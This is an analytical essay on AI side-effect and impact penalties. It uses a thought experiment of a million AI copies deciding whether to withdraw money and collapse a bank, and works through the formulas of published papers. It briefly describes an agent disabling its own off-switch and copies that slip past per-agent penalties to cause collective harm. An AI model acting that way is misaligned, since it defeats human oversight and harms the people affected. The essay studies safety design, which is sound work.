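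They are responding in part to the philosopher Julia Nefsky, who holds that people can help bring about a result without making a difference to it. In an evenly matched presidential election, a voter might have a 1 in 60 million chance of being decisive but, on Nefsky's view, a 50% chance of helping elect the better candidate. Many people may find the second figure a more natural reason to vote.

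To show why the first figure matters, Nye and colleagues imagine someone who can help organise a trade union on either the day shift or the night shift. The day shift needs three organisers. A childcare bill has a 50% chance of passing, and three other workers will come forward if it passes, but none will if it fails. The night shift needs four organisers, and the person has a 50% chance of persuading three others to join.

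If the newcomer takes part, each shift has a 50% chance of success. On the day shift, the newcomer cannot change the outcome, because there will be either enough organisers already or far too few. This is like voting in an election that is certain to be a landslide, without knowing which side will win. On the night shift, the newcomer's help makes the difference half the time. Nye and colleagues interpret Nefsky's view as giving no reason to prefer the night shift.

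### How much an agent needs to know

Hedden observes that learning more about the thresholds and about other people's behaviour usually lowers an act's expected effect. Suppose a wholesaler orders 1,000 chickens after every 1,000 sales. A shopper who knows nothing about the current count has an expected effect of one chicken. If she learned the exact count, her expected effect would fall to zero 999 times out of 1,000 and rise to 1,000 chickens the other time.

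Real knowledge is usually somewhere in between. Suppose that the shopper has an estimate of how many chickens other people will buy, and that her error follows a normal curve. The expected effect of her purchase is the chance that the others' total is exactly one short of a threshold, multiplied by 1,000. If her best guess is halfway between two thresholds and her standard error is 100 sales, each threshold is five standard errors away. The chance of hitting either one is about 3 in 100 million, so the expected effect is 0.00003 chickens. The same calculation with other errors gives:

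| Standard error of her estimate | Expected effect if her best guess is halfway between thresholds | Expected effect if her best guess is at a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 sales | 1.00 chickens | 1.00 chickens |
| 500 sales | 0.99 chickens | 1.01 chickens |
| 250 sales | 0.43 chickens | 1.60 chickens |
| 100 sales | 0.00003 chickens | 3.99 chickens |

Kagan's answer is almost exactly right, wherever the shopper thinks she is, if the error in her estimate is at least half the distance between thresholds. If the error is a tenth of that distance, his answer may be four times too low or tens of thousands of times too high. The wholesaler's rule and the shopper's purchase are the same in every row, so the expected effect changes only with what she knows about how far she is from the next order.

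## What published impact penalties measure when a copy is rarely decisive

Suppose a copy at the bank has no idea how many of the others will withdraw. The bank then fails with probability 0.5 if the copy leaves its money in, and with probability 0.500001 if it withdraws. An impact penalty can restrain the copy only if it penalizes that one-in-a-million difference, and the penalty must grow with the number of people the failure would hurt. Most of the penalties researchers have proposed since 2012 include the chance of being decisive in some form, but they usually leave out how many people would be hurt. The papers proposing them were written with a single AI in mind, so this section calculates the figures for the bank by putting the bank's numbers into their formulas.

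### Two orders of subtraction

In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong (2012) imagined an AI that writes the source code for a second AI and sends it down a wire. The wire has a small chance of erasing the code, so the first AI can compare a future in which the second one exists with a future in which it doesn't. Armstrong suggested sorting possible futures into groups by a huge number of measurements, such as every country's GDP and the volume of sewage pumped through every city. The impact is the change in each group's probability.

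The AI can forecast each future separately and subtract one forecast from the other, or it can forecast how far apart the two futures are likely to be. Armstrong preferred to subtract forecasts because chaos means that almost anything a machine does may eventually change where a hurricane strikes. If the AI has no idea where the hurricane will strike, each coast's chance of being hit is the same in both forecasts, and subtracting gives zero. But the AI can still be almost sure that the hurricane will strike different places in the two futures, so forecasting the difference would make nearly every act appear to have an enormous impact.

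Commenters on the post disagreed about whether this deals with chaos. One predicted that the AI would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel out its butterfly effects. Another replied that the penalty depends on the AI's own beliefs, which hardly change when it shuffles a few electrons. Similarly, what someone does today has no real effect on the odds of a coin toss tomorrow.

The breakfast that swings an election, in Armstrong and Levinstein, works like the hurricane. Suppose the other voters have a one-in-a-million chance of a tie, and that serving apricots instead of biscuits changes this voter's choice half the time, towards either candidate equally often. The two orders then give:

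| Act | Difference between the forecasts | Forecast of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Coughing just before a coin toss, if the cough rerandomises the coin | 0 | 1 in 2 |
| Serving apricots to the capricious voter | 0 | 1 in 2 million |
| Withdrawing one customer's money | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

The two columns agree for the withdrawal because a withdrawal can only push the bank towards failure. A designer can therefore subtract forecasts, which removes the chaos, and still measure the chance of being decisive.

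Some later formulas use the other order. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, defines one version of the penalty as the expected distance between the actual world and the baseline world. The measured impact then depends on how the AI pairs the two worlds. If it assumes that the other copies behave identically in both, a withdrawal has an impact of one in a million. If it simulates each world separately, with a fresh guess about the others each time, then half the time the bank fails in one simulation and survives in the other. The measured impact is then one half whether or not the copy withdraws, so the penalty gives the copy no reason to avoid withdrawing.

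Subtracting forecasts also works less well when the AI predicts well. An AI that could foresee exactly what apricots would do to the voter would no longer get a penalty of zero. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that in a chaotic environment such an agent predicts a large impact from every action, and so does nothing.

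### The largest shift in probability

Armstrong and Levinstein turned the idea of sorting futures into a formula:

R = max |P(V | on) − P(V | off)|.

Here V is a list of values for a great many variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io. "On" and "off" refer to whether the AI ever started running, and R is the largest change in the probability of any such list.

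If the only variable is whether the bank fails, R is one in a million for a single copy. Adding other variables doesn't raise it, as long as they exclude the customer's own account, which the copy is supposed to change. The withdrawal affects anything else only if exactly 499,999 others withdraw, and an act that makes a difference only in a case with probability p can't change the probability of any outcome by more than p. So R is at most one in a million, whether each resident would lose a dollar or a home if the bank failed.

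A larger weight μ doesn't help much, because it multiplies every penalty equally. A trivial change that is certain to happen can have an R close to 1. Whatever the value of μ, that change is penalized up to a million times as much as a withdrawal that might ruin the town.

Another of their proposals treats an AI as low impact if nobody could later tell that it had ever been on. An observer gathers data about the future until the data are about ten times as probable on one hypothesis, that the AI was on or that it was off, as on the other. But the bank's failure is only 1.000002 times as probable if a particular copy withdrew as if it didn't. Apart from the record of its withdrawal, that copy is practically undetectable, as is every other copy that helped to bring the bank down.

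### Expected utilities and imagined facts

Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest a penalty based on what people value:

R = max |E(u′ | F, on) − E(u′ | F, off)|.

E is an expected value. u′ is any member of a large set of utility functions, a set chosen to probably include whatever humans care about. F is any collection of facts compatible with the AI being either on or off. The penalty is the largest difference that any choice of u′ and F produces.

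If we ignore F and one of the functions adds up the losses of everybody in the town, the difference for a withdrawal is the chance of being decisive multiplied by the town's total loss. This is the expected impact, and it doubles if twice as many people would each lose the same amount.

But the result depends on the scale of the utility functions. A designer might reasonably put them all on a scale from 0 to 1 so that no single function dominates. Ruin for a village and ruin for a country could then each lower a function from 1 to 0, and a one-in-a-million chance of either would add one millionth to the penalty. The penalty reflects the size of the stakes only if the utilities can grow with the number of people affected.

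The facts cause a different problem. If F can include what the other copies do, one possible F is that exactly 499,999 of them withdraw. Given that fact, this copy's withdrawal is certain to destroy the bank. Since the formula takes the maximum over possible facts, it penalizes every copy for the town's whole loss, however unlikely the fact is. This would discourage withdrawals, but it would also discourage ordinary acts such as serving breakfast. If F is that the other voters are tied and that this voter will choose Alice if and only if he eats apricots, the formula penalizes the cook for the whole election, which is the result Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to avoid.

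Almost any act would be disastrous if certain facts were true, so an agent with this penalty might do nothing. A designer could limit the penalty to facts the AI already knows when it acts. The formula then once again gives the chance of being decisive times the stakes, as long as the utilities have the right scale.

### Relative reachability

The next penalties came out of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure impact by what an agent can no longer bring about. The reachability of a state y from a state x is

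reach(x, y) = max E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps from x to y, γ is a discount factor no larger than 1, and the maximum is over everything the agent might do. Without discounting (γ = 1), this is just the agent's best chance of ever getting to y. If s is the state the agent has reached, b is the baseline state and m is the number of possible states, the penalty is

d = (1/m) × Σ max(reach(b, y) − reach(s, y), 0).

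The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states, ignoring any gains. It replaces a cruder measure that depended only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline. That measure reached its maximum as soon as the agent did anything irreversible, so an agent that had broken one of a hundred vases incurred no further penalty for breaking the rest.

As defined, relative reachability reflects the chance of being decisive. If the copy cannot put the money back, a withdrawal lowers its best chance of reaching a state in which the bank survives the day from 0.5 to 0.499999. In the 2018 experiments, however, the agents estimated reachability with a shortcut that assumes nothing happens by chance. Once an agent has seen one state lead to another, it treats that route as reliable. A copy that had once seen the bank survive a withdrawal would therefore count survival as fully reachable,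 and its estimate would leave out the reduction of one millionth.

Another way to apply the penalty is to wait until evening and compare the actual town with the town as it would have been. The penalty is then zero 999,999 times in a million and large the other time, so its average is the same. But an agent that learns from experience has to encounter the rare case first. The agents in these experiments trained for 10,000 episodes, so they would have about a 1% chance of encountering a one-in-a-million event even once.

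The stakes are harder to account for. In an example that is not from the paper, a room is full of vases, each either whole or broken, and an agent can break vases but not mend them. Breaking one vase puts half of all the possible arrangements out of reach, since the vase is whole in half of them. Breaking two rules out three quarters, and breaking ten rules out 99.9%. Without discounting, the penalty is therefore practically the same for breaking twenty vases as for breaking a million. If the vases are replaced by residents who could lose their homes, the penalty is practically the same for a village street as for a city. Because the penalty can never exceed 1, a one-in-a-million chance of the worst possible outcome adds at most one millionth to it.

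As a possible remedy, Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting each state by how much people value being able to reach it. The weights could come from human feedback, but they would have to be able to grow with the number of people affected, since weights that always add up to 1 would restore the same ceiling.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) argues that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else later. An agent that breaks a vase can't put flowers in it tomorrow. The agent therefore earns extra reward for being able to complete possible future tasks, but only those that an imaginary twin, starting from the baseline, could complete too. Without this condition, the agent might take a person's lunch to keep it available for a future task involving lunch.

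When nothing happens by chance, this formula gives the same incentives as relative reachability. Otherwise, it averages over the copy's luck and its twin's luck separately. Suppose a future task is to pay in a cheque tomorrow, which needs an open bank. If the copy does nothing, the chance that both it and its twin succeed is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If it withdraws, the chance is 0.499999 × 0.5, or 0.2499995. The penalty is therefore half of one in a million, because the twin's bank would have failed half the time anyway. Every possible goal state has the same weight, so the size of the town doesn't affect the penalty.

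### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions besides its real task, and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue them:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The symbol ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect from auxiliary function i, with later rewards discounted, if it takes action a in state s and then pursues that function as well as possible. Both terms in the penalty are expected values, so it already accounts for the chance of being decisive. For a goal worth V if the bank survives and nothing if it fails, inaction gives 0.5V and a withdrawal gives 0.499999V. The difference is V/1,000,000, which is the one-in-a-million chance that the withdrawal is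 decisive multiplied by the stake, V.

But the next step in the method removes the stake. Because the units of a reward function are arbitrary, Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the total the agent could expect after doing nothing, which here is 0.5V. V cancels, so the result is two in a million whether V is one dollar or a billion.

The penalty's weight would have to be at least 500,000 to outweigh a task reward of 1. The default weight in the experiments was 0.67. At any weight above 1, the agents never finished the task, because reaching the goal ended the episode and every auxiliary goal with it.

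They also mention dividing by the penalty for some mild action, so that the result would still reflect how much is at stake. If the mild action is moving a single dollar and one auxiliary function is the town's total wealth, a withdrawal would count as much as a thousand mild actions. Doubling the town's losses would double that number, and switching from dollars to cents would not change it.

It would still need an auxiliary function that depends on the town's wealth. Turner and colleagues generated their functions by assigning each state a random number between 0 and 1. They used thirty functions by default and found, surprisingly, that as few as five were enough to prevent side effects in a small world. But a state's random number doesn't increase with the number of people who lose their jobs in that state.

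The auxiliary goals also concern what the agent itself can achieve. Naiff and Goel call such measures "indexical", and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) likewise observes that they protect the agent's own future options. A copy that manages one account may lose some options if its customer loses $1,000, but the same loss to 999,999 strangers might not change its options. Designers can add a function that covers the strangers, but they would then be telling the agent what matters, which this kind of penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. Lindner and colleagues argue that designers cannot avoid this, because no measure of change can separate harmful effects from harmless ones without some notion of value.

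Timing also affects the penalty, because Qᵢ assumes that the agent will do its best for the auxiliary goal from the next step onwards. If whether the bank survives is decided in the evening, a copy that withdraws in the morning could put the money back at lunchtime, so the withdrawal hardly changes Qᵢ. Turner and colleagues describe the same problem with an agent that disables its own off-switch before it is due to be shut down. The penalty is only 1, although being active instead of shut down is worth 250 at their discount rate. To fix this, they imagine the agent acting once and then idling for several steps before they make the comparison. In the bank example, the idling would have to last until after closing time.

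### From gridworlds to language models

The early tests took place in gridworlds, small simulated rooms where an agent moves from square to square. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues tested an agent that had to push a box out of its way. Under the cruder reachability measure, the agent pushed the box into a corner for good, while under relative reachability and the attainable-utility measure it took a slightly longer route that left the box recoverable. Turner and colleagues used five small worlds with hazards such as a pacing human and an off-switch. The planning version of their method passed all five. An ordinary agent failed three, and relative reachability failed two, mainly because of its baseline and because it ignored gains.

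In each of these test worlds, a single AI agent determined whether the damage happened, so a penalty on its counterfactual impact had a large effect to measure. The tests did not cover cases where damage happens only if half a million agents act.

Newer penalties keep much of this structure. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that inaction is still a common baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) also subtracts the value of doing nothing from the value of acting, but penalises only changes for the worse. The method in Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) can take scores from any set of evaluators, and it adjusts the penalty's weight as the system runs.

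*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) has the penalty most relevant to rare events, because it combines explicit beliefs with a ranking of goals. The penalty is the average change in the expected value of several auxiliary utilities, each between 0 and 1, so a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the town adds at most one in a million. But avoiding impact ranks above the ordinary task, so in a strict ranking even that tiny amount would outweigh the customer's $50, and the copy would leave the money in the bank.

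In practice, the ranking is a set of weights. Nayebi's proof requires the weight on impact to be more than 2B/c times the weight on the task, where B is the most the task can be worth and c is, in effect, the smallest impact the ranking has to cover. If c is one in a million, the ratio must be more than two million times B. An agent with those weights would also refuse any other act with a one-in-a-million chance of disturbing an auxiliary utility, however little anyone cared about that utility. Most useful work probably carries such a chance. Nayebi also requires any sub-agent a system launches to inherit the same goals, but this gives each sub-agent its own small penalty without adding the penalties together.

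Researchers have mostly looked for side effects in language-model agents during evaluation, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). An exception is *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), in which agents could do one team favours that damaged an absent team's work. An explicit penalty for such damage cut the share of these "trap" favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also became a little less helpful, granting 70.5% of favours instead of 77.5%. So a side-effect penalty can change how language-model agents behave, at least when the harm can be traced to a particular favour.

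### Telling each AI to ignore the others

In 2012 Armstrong thought that large numbers of AIs might help. The first successful low-impact AI could change society just by succeeding, and a commitment to running a million such experiments might make any single run matter less. To address the joint impact they warn about, Armstrong and Levinstein propose making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others. They call this a patch for one particular problem, and admit that people stop patching an idea when they run out of objections, which may be before it is safe.

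They cite Armstrong's post *Utility vs Probability* for a method of making an AI act as if an event were more or less likely without giving it false beliefs. Suppose an AI thinks the chance of rain is one third, and carrying an umbrella gains 3 points in the rain and loses 2 in the dry. The expected gain is 3 × ⅓ − 2 × ⅔, or −⅓, so it leaves the umbrella at home. If its designers double all its utilities for rainy futures, the expected gain becomes 6 × ⅓ − 2 × ⅔, or +⅔, and it takes the umbrella. It behaves as if rain and dry weather were equally likely, although it still believes the chance of rain is one third. Indifference is the extreme case, in which the designers multiply those utilities by zero and the AI acts as if it could never rain.

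This simple version of the trick works only if the AI cannot affect the event. If it can, it may try to bring about whichever outcome now scores higher, so the designers have to add a correction that makes both outcomes equally attractive. The correction can still fail when new information arrives, for example if somebody the AI dislikes bets on the outcome. Copies that can launch other copies, or start a rush by withdrawing early, affect what the others do.

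Suppose the method works perfectly at the bank. Each copy gives no weight to futures in which the other copies are active, so it acts as if it were alone. The bank can survive 499,999 withdrawals, so a single one cannot break it. The method therefore lowers the copy's measured impact from one in a million to zero. That impact was the only part of the calculation that could have stopped the copy, so it withdraws.

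Ignoring other agents does work for Arbital's pair of systems, each of which would take over if the other stopped. An AI that ignores its partner can't assume the work would get done anyway, so it counts the whole effect as its own. This works because the effect needs only one agent, unlike effects that need several.

Armstrong and Levinstein's laser example needs two AIs, Alice and Bob. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser can deflect it if somebody supplies both coordinates of the target. Saving the planet is a very large impact, so a single low-impact AI would refuse to help. The designers therefore ask Alice for one coordinate and Bob for the other, and make each AI care only about futures in which the other is off. Alice reasons that the laser will miss without Bob's coordinate, so giving the correct answer changes almost nothing. Bob reasons the same way about Alice. Both answer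 correctly, and the laser hits the asteroid.

| Case | Agents needed | One agent's impact, given what the others do | One agent's impact if it ignores the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbital's pair | 1 | Almost zero | The whole effect |
| Alice and Bob's laser | 2 | The whole effect | Almost zero |
| The bank, with 700,000 withdrawals | 500,000 | Zero | Zero |

So the paper uses indifference both to prevent large joint effects and to produce one. In the laser example, the designers wanted the joint effect and chose it in advance. Armstrong and Levinstein say that the arrangement still rules out harmful extras, such as something dangerous hidden in a coordinate. That protects against harm Alice could do alone, but not against harm like the town's loss, which no copy could cause alone.

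The arrangement also depends on Alice and Bob not meeting. If they were robots that could see each other, each would have to act as if the other were off while watching it move. Armstrong and Levinstein expect the robots' behaviour to become undefined in that case. Copies at a bank could easily notice signs of one another, such as a sudden rise in withdrawals.

A later passage in the paper, about extending low impact to new situations, comes close to the bank's problem. It describes a rule under which nothing happens if the other AI is off and a nuclear war starts if it is on. An AI that considers only futures in which the other is off would rate this rule as perfectly safe. Armstrong and Levinstein would like to exclude such rules as artificial, but they know of no easy way to tell them from natural ones. "Withdraw the money if another bank pays more" is a natural rule, and it is also harmless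 when the other copies are off and ruinous when they are on.

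## A worked test: does an expected-impact penalty restrain a million copies?

Most published penalties leave out how much the town would lose, so their weakness at the bank doesn't settle whether a penalty that included the loss would work. Such a penalty is easy to write down. A withdrawal earns the customer $50, and the copy pays for the expected harm dollar for dollar:

U = 50 − p × $1 billion.

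Here p is the copy's chance of being decisive, and the weight μ is 1. Holding back scores zero, so a copy withdraws if U is positive, which happens when p is below 1 in 20 million. The results below are original calculations about an invented bank, not published findings. They assume that the copies decide separately.

### Complete uncertainty about the others

A copy that has no idea how many of the others will withdraw expects to do $1,000 of harm, as in the example of agents who round down. Withdrawing therefore scores −950, so no copy withdraws and the bank survives. A penalty with a tenth of the weight would still have been enough to prevent the withdrawals.

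The penalty can also restrain a better-informed copy. Ord's lower bound on p is 2w/n for any forecast with a single peak, where w is the chance of the less likely result. With a million copies and $1 billion at stake, the penalty is at least $2,000 × w, which is more than $50 whenever w is above 2.5%. A copy with a single-peaked forecast therefore holds back as long as it gives both the bank's survival and its failure more than a 2.5% chance.

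This is more caution than the bank needs, because 499,999 copies could have withdrawn safely and earned their customers about $25 million. But that forgone gain is small compared with the $1 billion loss avoided.

### Near-certain failure

Now suppose that a copy is 99% sure that about 700,000 others will withdraw. In the remaining 1% of cases, it has no idea what they will do. It is almost never decisive in the first situation, so nearly all of p comes from the second:

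p = 0.01 × 1/1,000,000 = 1 in 100 million.

The penalty is $10, and withdrawing scores 50 − 10 = 40. Every copy withdraws, the bank fails, and the town loses $1 billion in exchange for $50 million. The penalties of all million copies add up to only $10 million.

Each copy is right about its own choice. If it held back, it would give up $50 for a 1 in 100 million chance of saving the bank. The penalty fails because it never measures the difference between a million withdrawals and none.

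A larger weight helps only up to a point, because for any μ, a sufficiently confident forecast of failure makes the penalty too small. Any μ above 5 would stop the withdrawals in this example. But if the copy were 99.99% sure of the 700,000 withdrawals, the penalty before weighting would be 10 cents, and μ would have to be above 500. At that weight, a copy would refuse any $50 task with more than 10 cents of expected harm, which might rule out sending a parcel by van.

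A confident forecast of safety is just as dangerous. Suppose each copy is 99% sure that only about 100,000 others will withdraw, and again has no idea how many will in the remaining 1% of cases. The penalty is still $10, so every copy withdraws. The bank fails, although each copy had given it a 99.5% chance of surviving.

### Copies that respond to one another

The forecast of safety was wrong because the copies ignored how the others would respond to the same forecast. Suppose instead that each copy withdraws with probability q, independently of the others, and that they all know q. They adjust q until they reach an equilibrium, where none of them would do better by changing its own choice. Election turnout can settle in a similar way, since a vote matters more when fewer people vote.

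If q is zero, nobody is near the threshold, so the penalty is zero and every copy would rather withdraw. If q is 50%, the formula for independent votes gives p ≈ 0.0008. The penalty is then about $798,000, and every copy would rather hold back. In between, there is a value of q at which the penalty is exactly $50. To find it, solve

$798,000 × e^(−2n(q − ½)²) = $50, with n = 1,000,000.

The exponential has to be about 0.000063, so 2n(q − ½)² is about 9.68 and q is 0.22 percentage points from one half, at either 49.78% or 50.22%.

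| Chance that each copy withdraws | Penalty for withdrawing | Better choice for one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 49.68% | about a tenth of a cent | withdraw |
| 49.78% | $50 | either |
| 49.88% | about $45,000 | hold back |
| 50% | about $798,000 | hold back |
| 50.12% | about $45,000 | hold back |
| 50.22% | $50 | either |
| 70% | practically zero | withdraw |
| 100% | zero | withdraw |

The point at 49.78% is stable. If q rises a little, the penalty grows and fewer copies withdraw, and if q falls, the penalty shrinks and more withdraw. The point at 50.22% is unstable, because a small rise in q lowers the penalty and more copies withdraw until all of them do, which is a second stable point.

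When q is 49.78%, the expected total is 497,800 withdrawals, with a standard deviation of 500. The threshold is 4.4 standard deviations higher, so the bank has about a 5 in a million chance of failing. The expected loss is roughly $5,400, while the customers gain $24.9 million. No other shared value of q gives a better expected result. If q were slightly higher, each extra withdrawal would gain $50 but add more than $50 to the expected loss.

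This success follows from a general result. *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman, 2014) discusses a rule that gives each agent its marginal contribution, or counterfactual impact on the group's total. Under that rule, the group's best outcome is always an equilibrium. At the bank, that outcome is exactly 499,999 withdrawals. None of those copies would gain by stopping, and one more withdrawal would break the bank.

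The difficulty is deciding which copies belong to the 499,999. *Cooperation in Threshold Public Projects with Binary Actions* (2021) notes the same difficulty in a simple model of a project that needs a minimum number of participants, where any large enough set of participants is an equilibrium. The penalty doesn't single out one set, so the copies in this example randomise.

The result also doesn't show that the copies avoid bad equilibria. If every copy withdraws, each has an impact of zero, so none has a reason to stop. Which stable point the copies reach depends on where they start. The safe point and the tipping point are only 0.44 percentage points apart, or about 4,400 copies.

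That gap is small compared with the shifts a piece of news could cause. Suppose the copies settle at 49.78% because they believe their choices are independent, but the day's news shifts them all together, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The chance of failure is then about 46%, not 5 in a million.

If the copies allow for the shared shift when they calculate p, they do much better. By the 1/n law, the penalty is $1,000 times the height of the forecast curve at 50%. It equals $50 when the expected share is 43.1%. The bank then has about a 2.7 in 10,000 chance of failing, and the customers still gain $21.5 million. So the penalty can produce a sensible safety margin, but only if the copies know how much they are likely to shift together.

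### Whether the penalties add up

A regulator who adds up the copies' penalties will usually get the wrong figure for how much harm the model is expected to do. Suppose there are ten copies and a bank that fails if at least nine withdraw. If exactly nine withdraw, each of the nine is decisive, and penalizing each for the difference it made counts the town's loss nine times. If all ten withdraw, the town loses just as much, but no copy is decisive, so the penalties add up to zero.

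The same thing happens with a million copies. Suppose that every total is equally likely, that the bank fails if at least a share t of the copies withdraw, and that the developer sets the penalties after counting the withdrawals. The developer penalizes the copies that withdrew only if their total equals the threshold, which has a chance of about 1 in a million. In that case, t × 1,000,000 copies each get a penalty equal to the whole loss, so the expected total penalty is t times the loss. But the bank fails whenever the share is t or more, so the expected loss is 1 − t times the full amount.

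| Share of copies needed to break the bank | Expected loss | Expected sum of penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $900 million | $100 million |
| 50% | $500 million | $500 million |
| 90% | $100 million | $900 million |

The two sums agree at 50% only by coincidence. Charging the copies in advance doesn't solve the problem. A copy that knows nothing about the others pays $1,000 whatever the threshold is, and on average half of the copies withdraw, so the expected sum is $500 million in every row. (The two methods give different sums because a copy is more likely to withdraw on days when many others do. The advance penalty ignores this.)

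The mismatch is larger at the two stable points. At 49.78%, the expected penalties add up to $24.9 million, more than 4,000 times the expected loss. When every copy withdraws, the penalties add up to zero and the loss is $1 billion. So a low sum can mean either that the bank is safe or that it is certain to fail.

### Sharing out the whole loss

A developer could instead divide the actual loss among the copies that withdrew. One way is to use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. It treats the copies as withdrawing one at a time, in random order, and assigns each copy the loss it adds when its turn comes. A copy's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders. If 700,000 copies withdraw, the one in position 500,000 is assigned the whole $1 billion. Every copy is equally likely to be in that position, so each has a Shapley value of $1 billion ÷ 700,000, or about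 $1,429.

These charges always add up to the loss, and they restrain the copies even when failure is nearly certain. In the example with a 99% chance of 700,000 withdrawals, the expected charge is about $1,420, so a copy holds back. It is also no longer an equilibrium for every copy to withdraw, because each would pay $1,000 to gain $50.

However, the good equilibrium gets worse. If the copies randomise independently, they settle where the expected charge for withdrawing is $50. Near the threshold, each copy's share of the loss is about $2,000, so the bank must have a 2.5% chance of failing, which happens when q is about 49.90%. The expected loss is then $25 million, which wipes out the customers' entire gain. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues describe the same trade-off more generally. Shapley charges add up to the total and always allow an equilibrium, but in some cases even the best equilibrium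 is only half as good as the best possible outcome.

Other details of the setting matter too. *Compensation Design* (2026) finds that when payments must stay within a budget and participants have private costs, the standard Shapley rule may have no equilibrium without randomisation.

Shapley charges also don't correct a copy's mistaken forecast that the bank is safe. A copy that is 99% sure there will be only 100,000 withdrawals expects to pay about $7, so it still withdraws. If people outside the developer's control have already made the bank's failure certain, a copy may decline to withdraw and lose its customer $50 without saving the bank.

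Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024) tried a similar division of blame in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*. They studied robots that do harm only together, such as warehouse robots that block a corridor when several carry large shelves through it. A central monitor measures the joint harm and divides the penalty among the robots, with larger shares for those that could have reduced it more. In a test with two mobile robots, 40.3% of the states they encountered were harmful when they ignored side effects. Penalizing each robot for the difference it made lowered this only to 38.9%, while the divided penalty lowered it to 10.3%.

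The formula would need changes before a developer could use it at the bank, which involves a million copies rather than two robots. With 700,000 withdrawals, no single copy could have reduced the loss, so the formula gives all million copies the same $1,000 share, including the 300,000 that made no withdrawal. Rustagi and Saisubramanian also rank the assigned task above avoiding side effects, so a copy that followed their ranking would still withdraw the money to earn the $50.

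### Small allowances multiplied by a million

Some proposals let an agent do a limited amount of harm or disruption. Amodei and colleagues mention giving it a "budget" of impact. *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (TurnTrout, 2020) compares two ways to do this. The agent can choose the best plan whose impact is below a fixed limit, or it can subtract a scaled penalty from each plan's value. Either way, TurnTrout suggests starting with an allowance as small as the impact of making one paperclip and raising it slowly until the agent does something useful.

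The ordinary penalty, U = u − μR, also allows some expected harm. For a task worth $50, a copy accepts up to $50/μ of it. With a μ of 1, that is $50 per copy, or $50 million for a million copies. Armstrong and Levinstein's cap on the task reward doesn't prevent this, because it applies to each AI separately.

For harms that simply add up, such as exhaust fumes, the developer can divide the total harm it will allow by the number of copies. If the town can tolerate $1 million of damage, each copy's limit is $1. At the bank, this limit would stop the withdrawals in the first two cases, where the expected harms were $1,000 and $10. But if the copies were 99.99% sure that 700,000 others would withdraw, the expected harm would be 10 cents. Every copy could then withdraw within its limit, and the town would lose a thousand times what it can tolerate.

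According to TurnTrout, it is safe to raise the allowance gradually if every catastrophic plan has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan and the reasonable plans differ enough in value. The agent will then settle on a reasonable plan well before a catastrophic one becomes attractive. This works for a single agent whose catastrophes are measured as large impacts. But a withdrawal that helps ruin the town can have almost no individual impact, so it may score as safer than paying a bill a day late.

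A shared allowance avoids this problem. The developer could issue 400,000 withdrawal permits and require a copy to use one before it moves any money. The customers would gain $20 million and the bank would have 100,000 withdrawals to spare. But the developer would have to recognise in advance that withdrawals need counting, know roughly where the threshold is, and keep count across all the copies.

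### Learning from experience

So far, the copies have calculated p from a forecast. An agent that learns by trial and error would have to estimate it from what happens. The typical error in a count of rare events is about the square root of the count, so an estimate within 10% requires about 100 occurrences. In general, as *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) explains, estimating a small probability p with a relative error of δ takes about

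N = 1/(p × δ²)

trials. For a one-in-a-million event and an error of 10%, N is 100 million. An error of 1% takes 10 billion trials, an example that *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) works through. If each trial is one day at the bank, 100 million trials take about 274,000 years.

Sharing experience among the copies helps less than one might expect, because they all see the same total each day. Some copies are decisive on days when exactly 499,999 or 500,000 withdraw, and no copy is decisive on any other day. If every total is equally likely, this happens on about 2 days in a million, so the copies would need about 50 million days to observe 100 such days.

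Even this assumes the copies can see the daily total. If they see only whether the bank failed, they have to compare the failure rate on days when a particular copy withdrew with the rate on days when it didn't. The rates might be 50.0001% and 50%. Measuring that difference to within 10% would take about 100 trillion days, because the random variation in whether the bank fails is much larger than the effect of one withdrawal.

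### Simulators

A simulator makes trials much easier to run, and some impact penalties already rely on one. Krakovna and colleagues catch delayed effects by comparing two imagined futures in which the agent does nothing further, one starting from its current state and the other from the baseline. But simulating 100 million days with a million language-model agents would require 100 trillion decisions.

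Engineers have several ways to estimate the probability of a rare event with fewer trials. One is to change the simulated world so that the event happens more often, then correct the estimate for the change, as *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) does. This is like testing a dice game with a loaded die and adjusting the results for the loading. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) trains an algorithm to choose the changes for systems that make long sequences of decisions.

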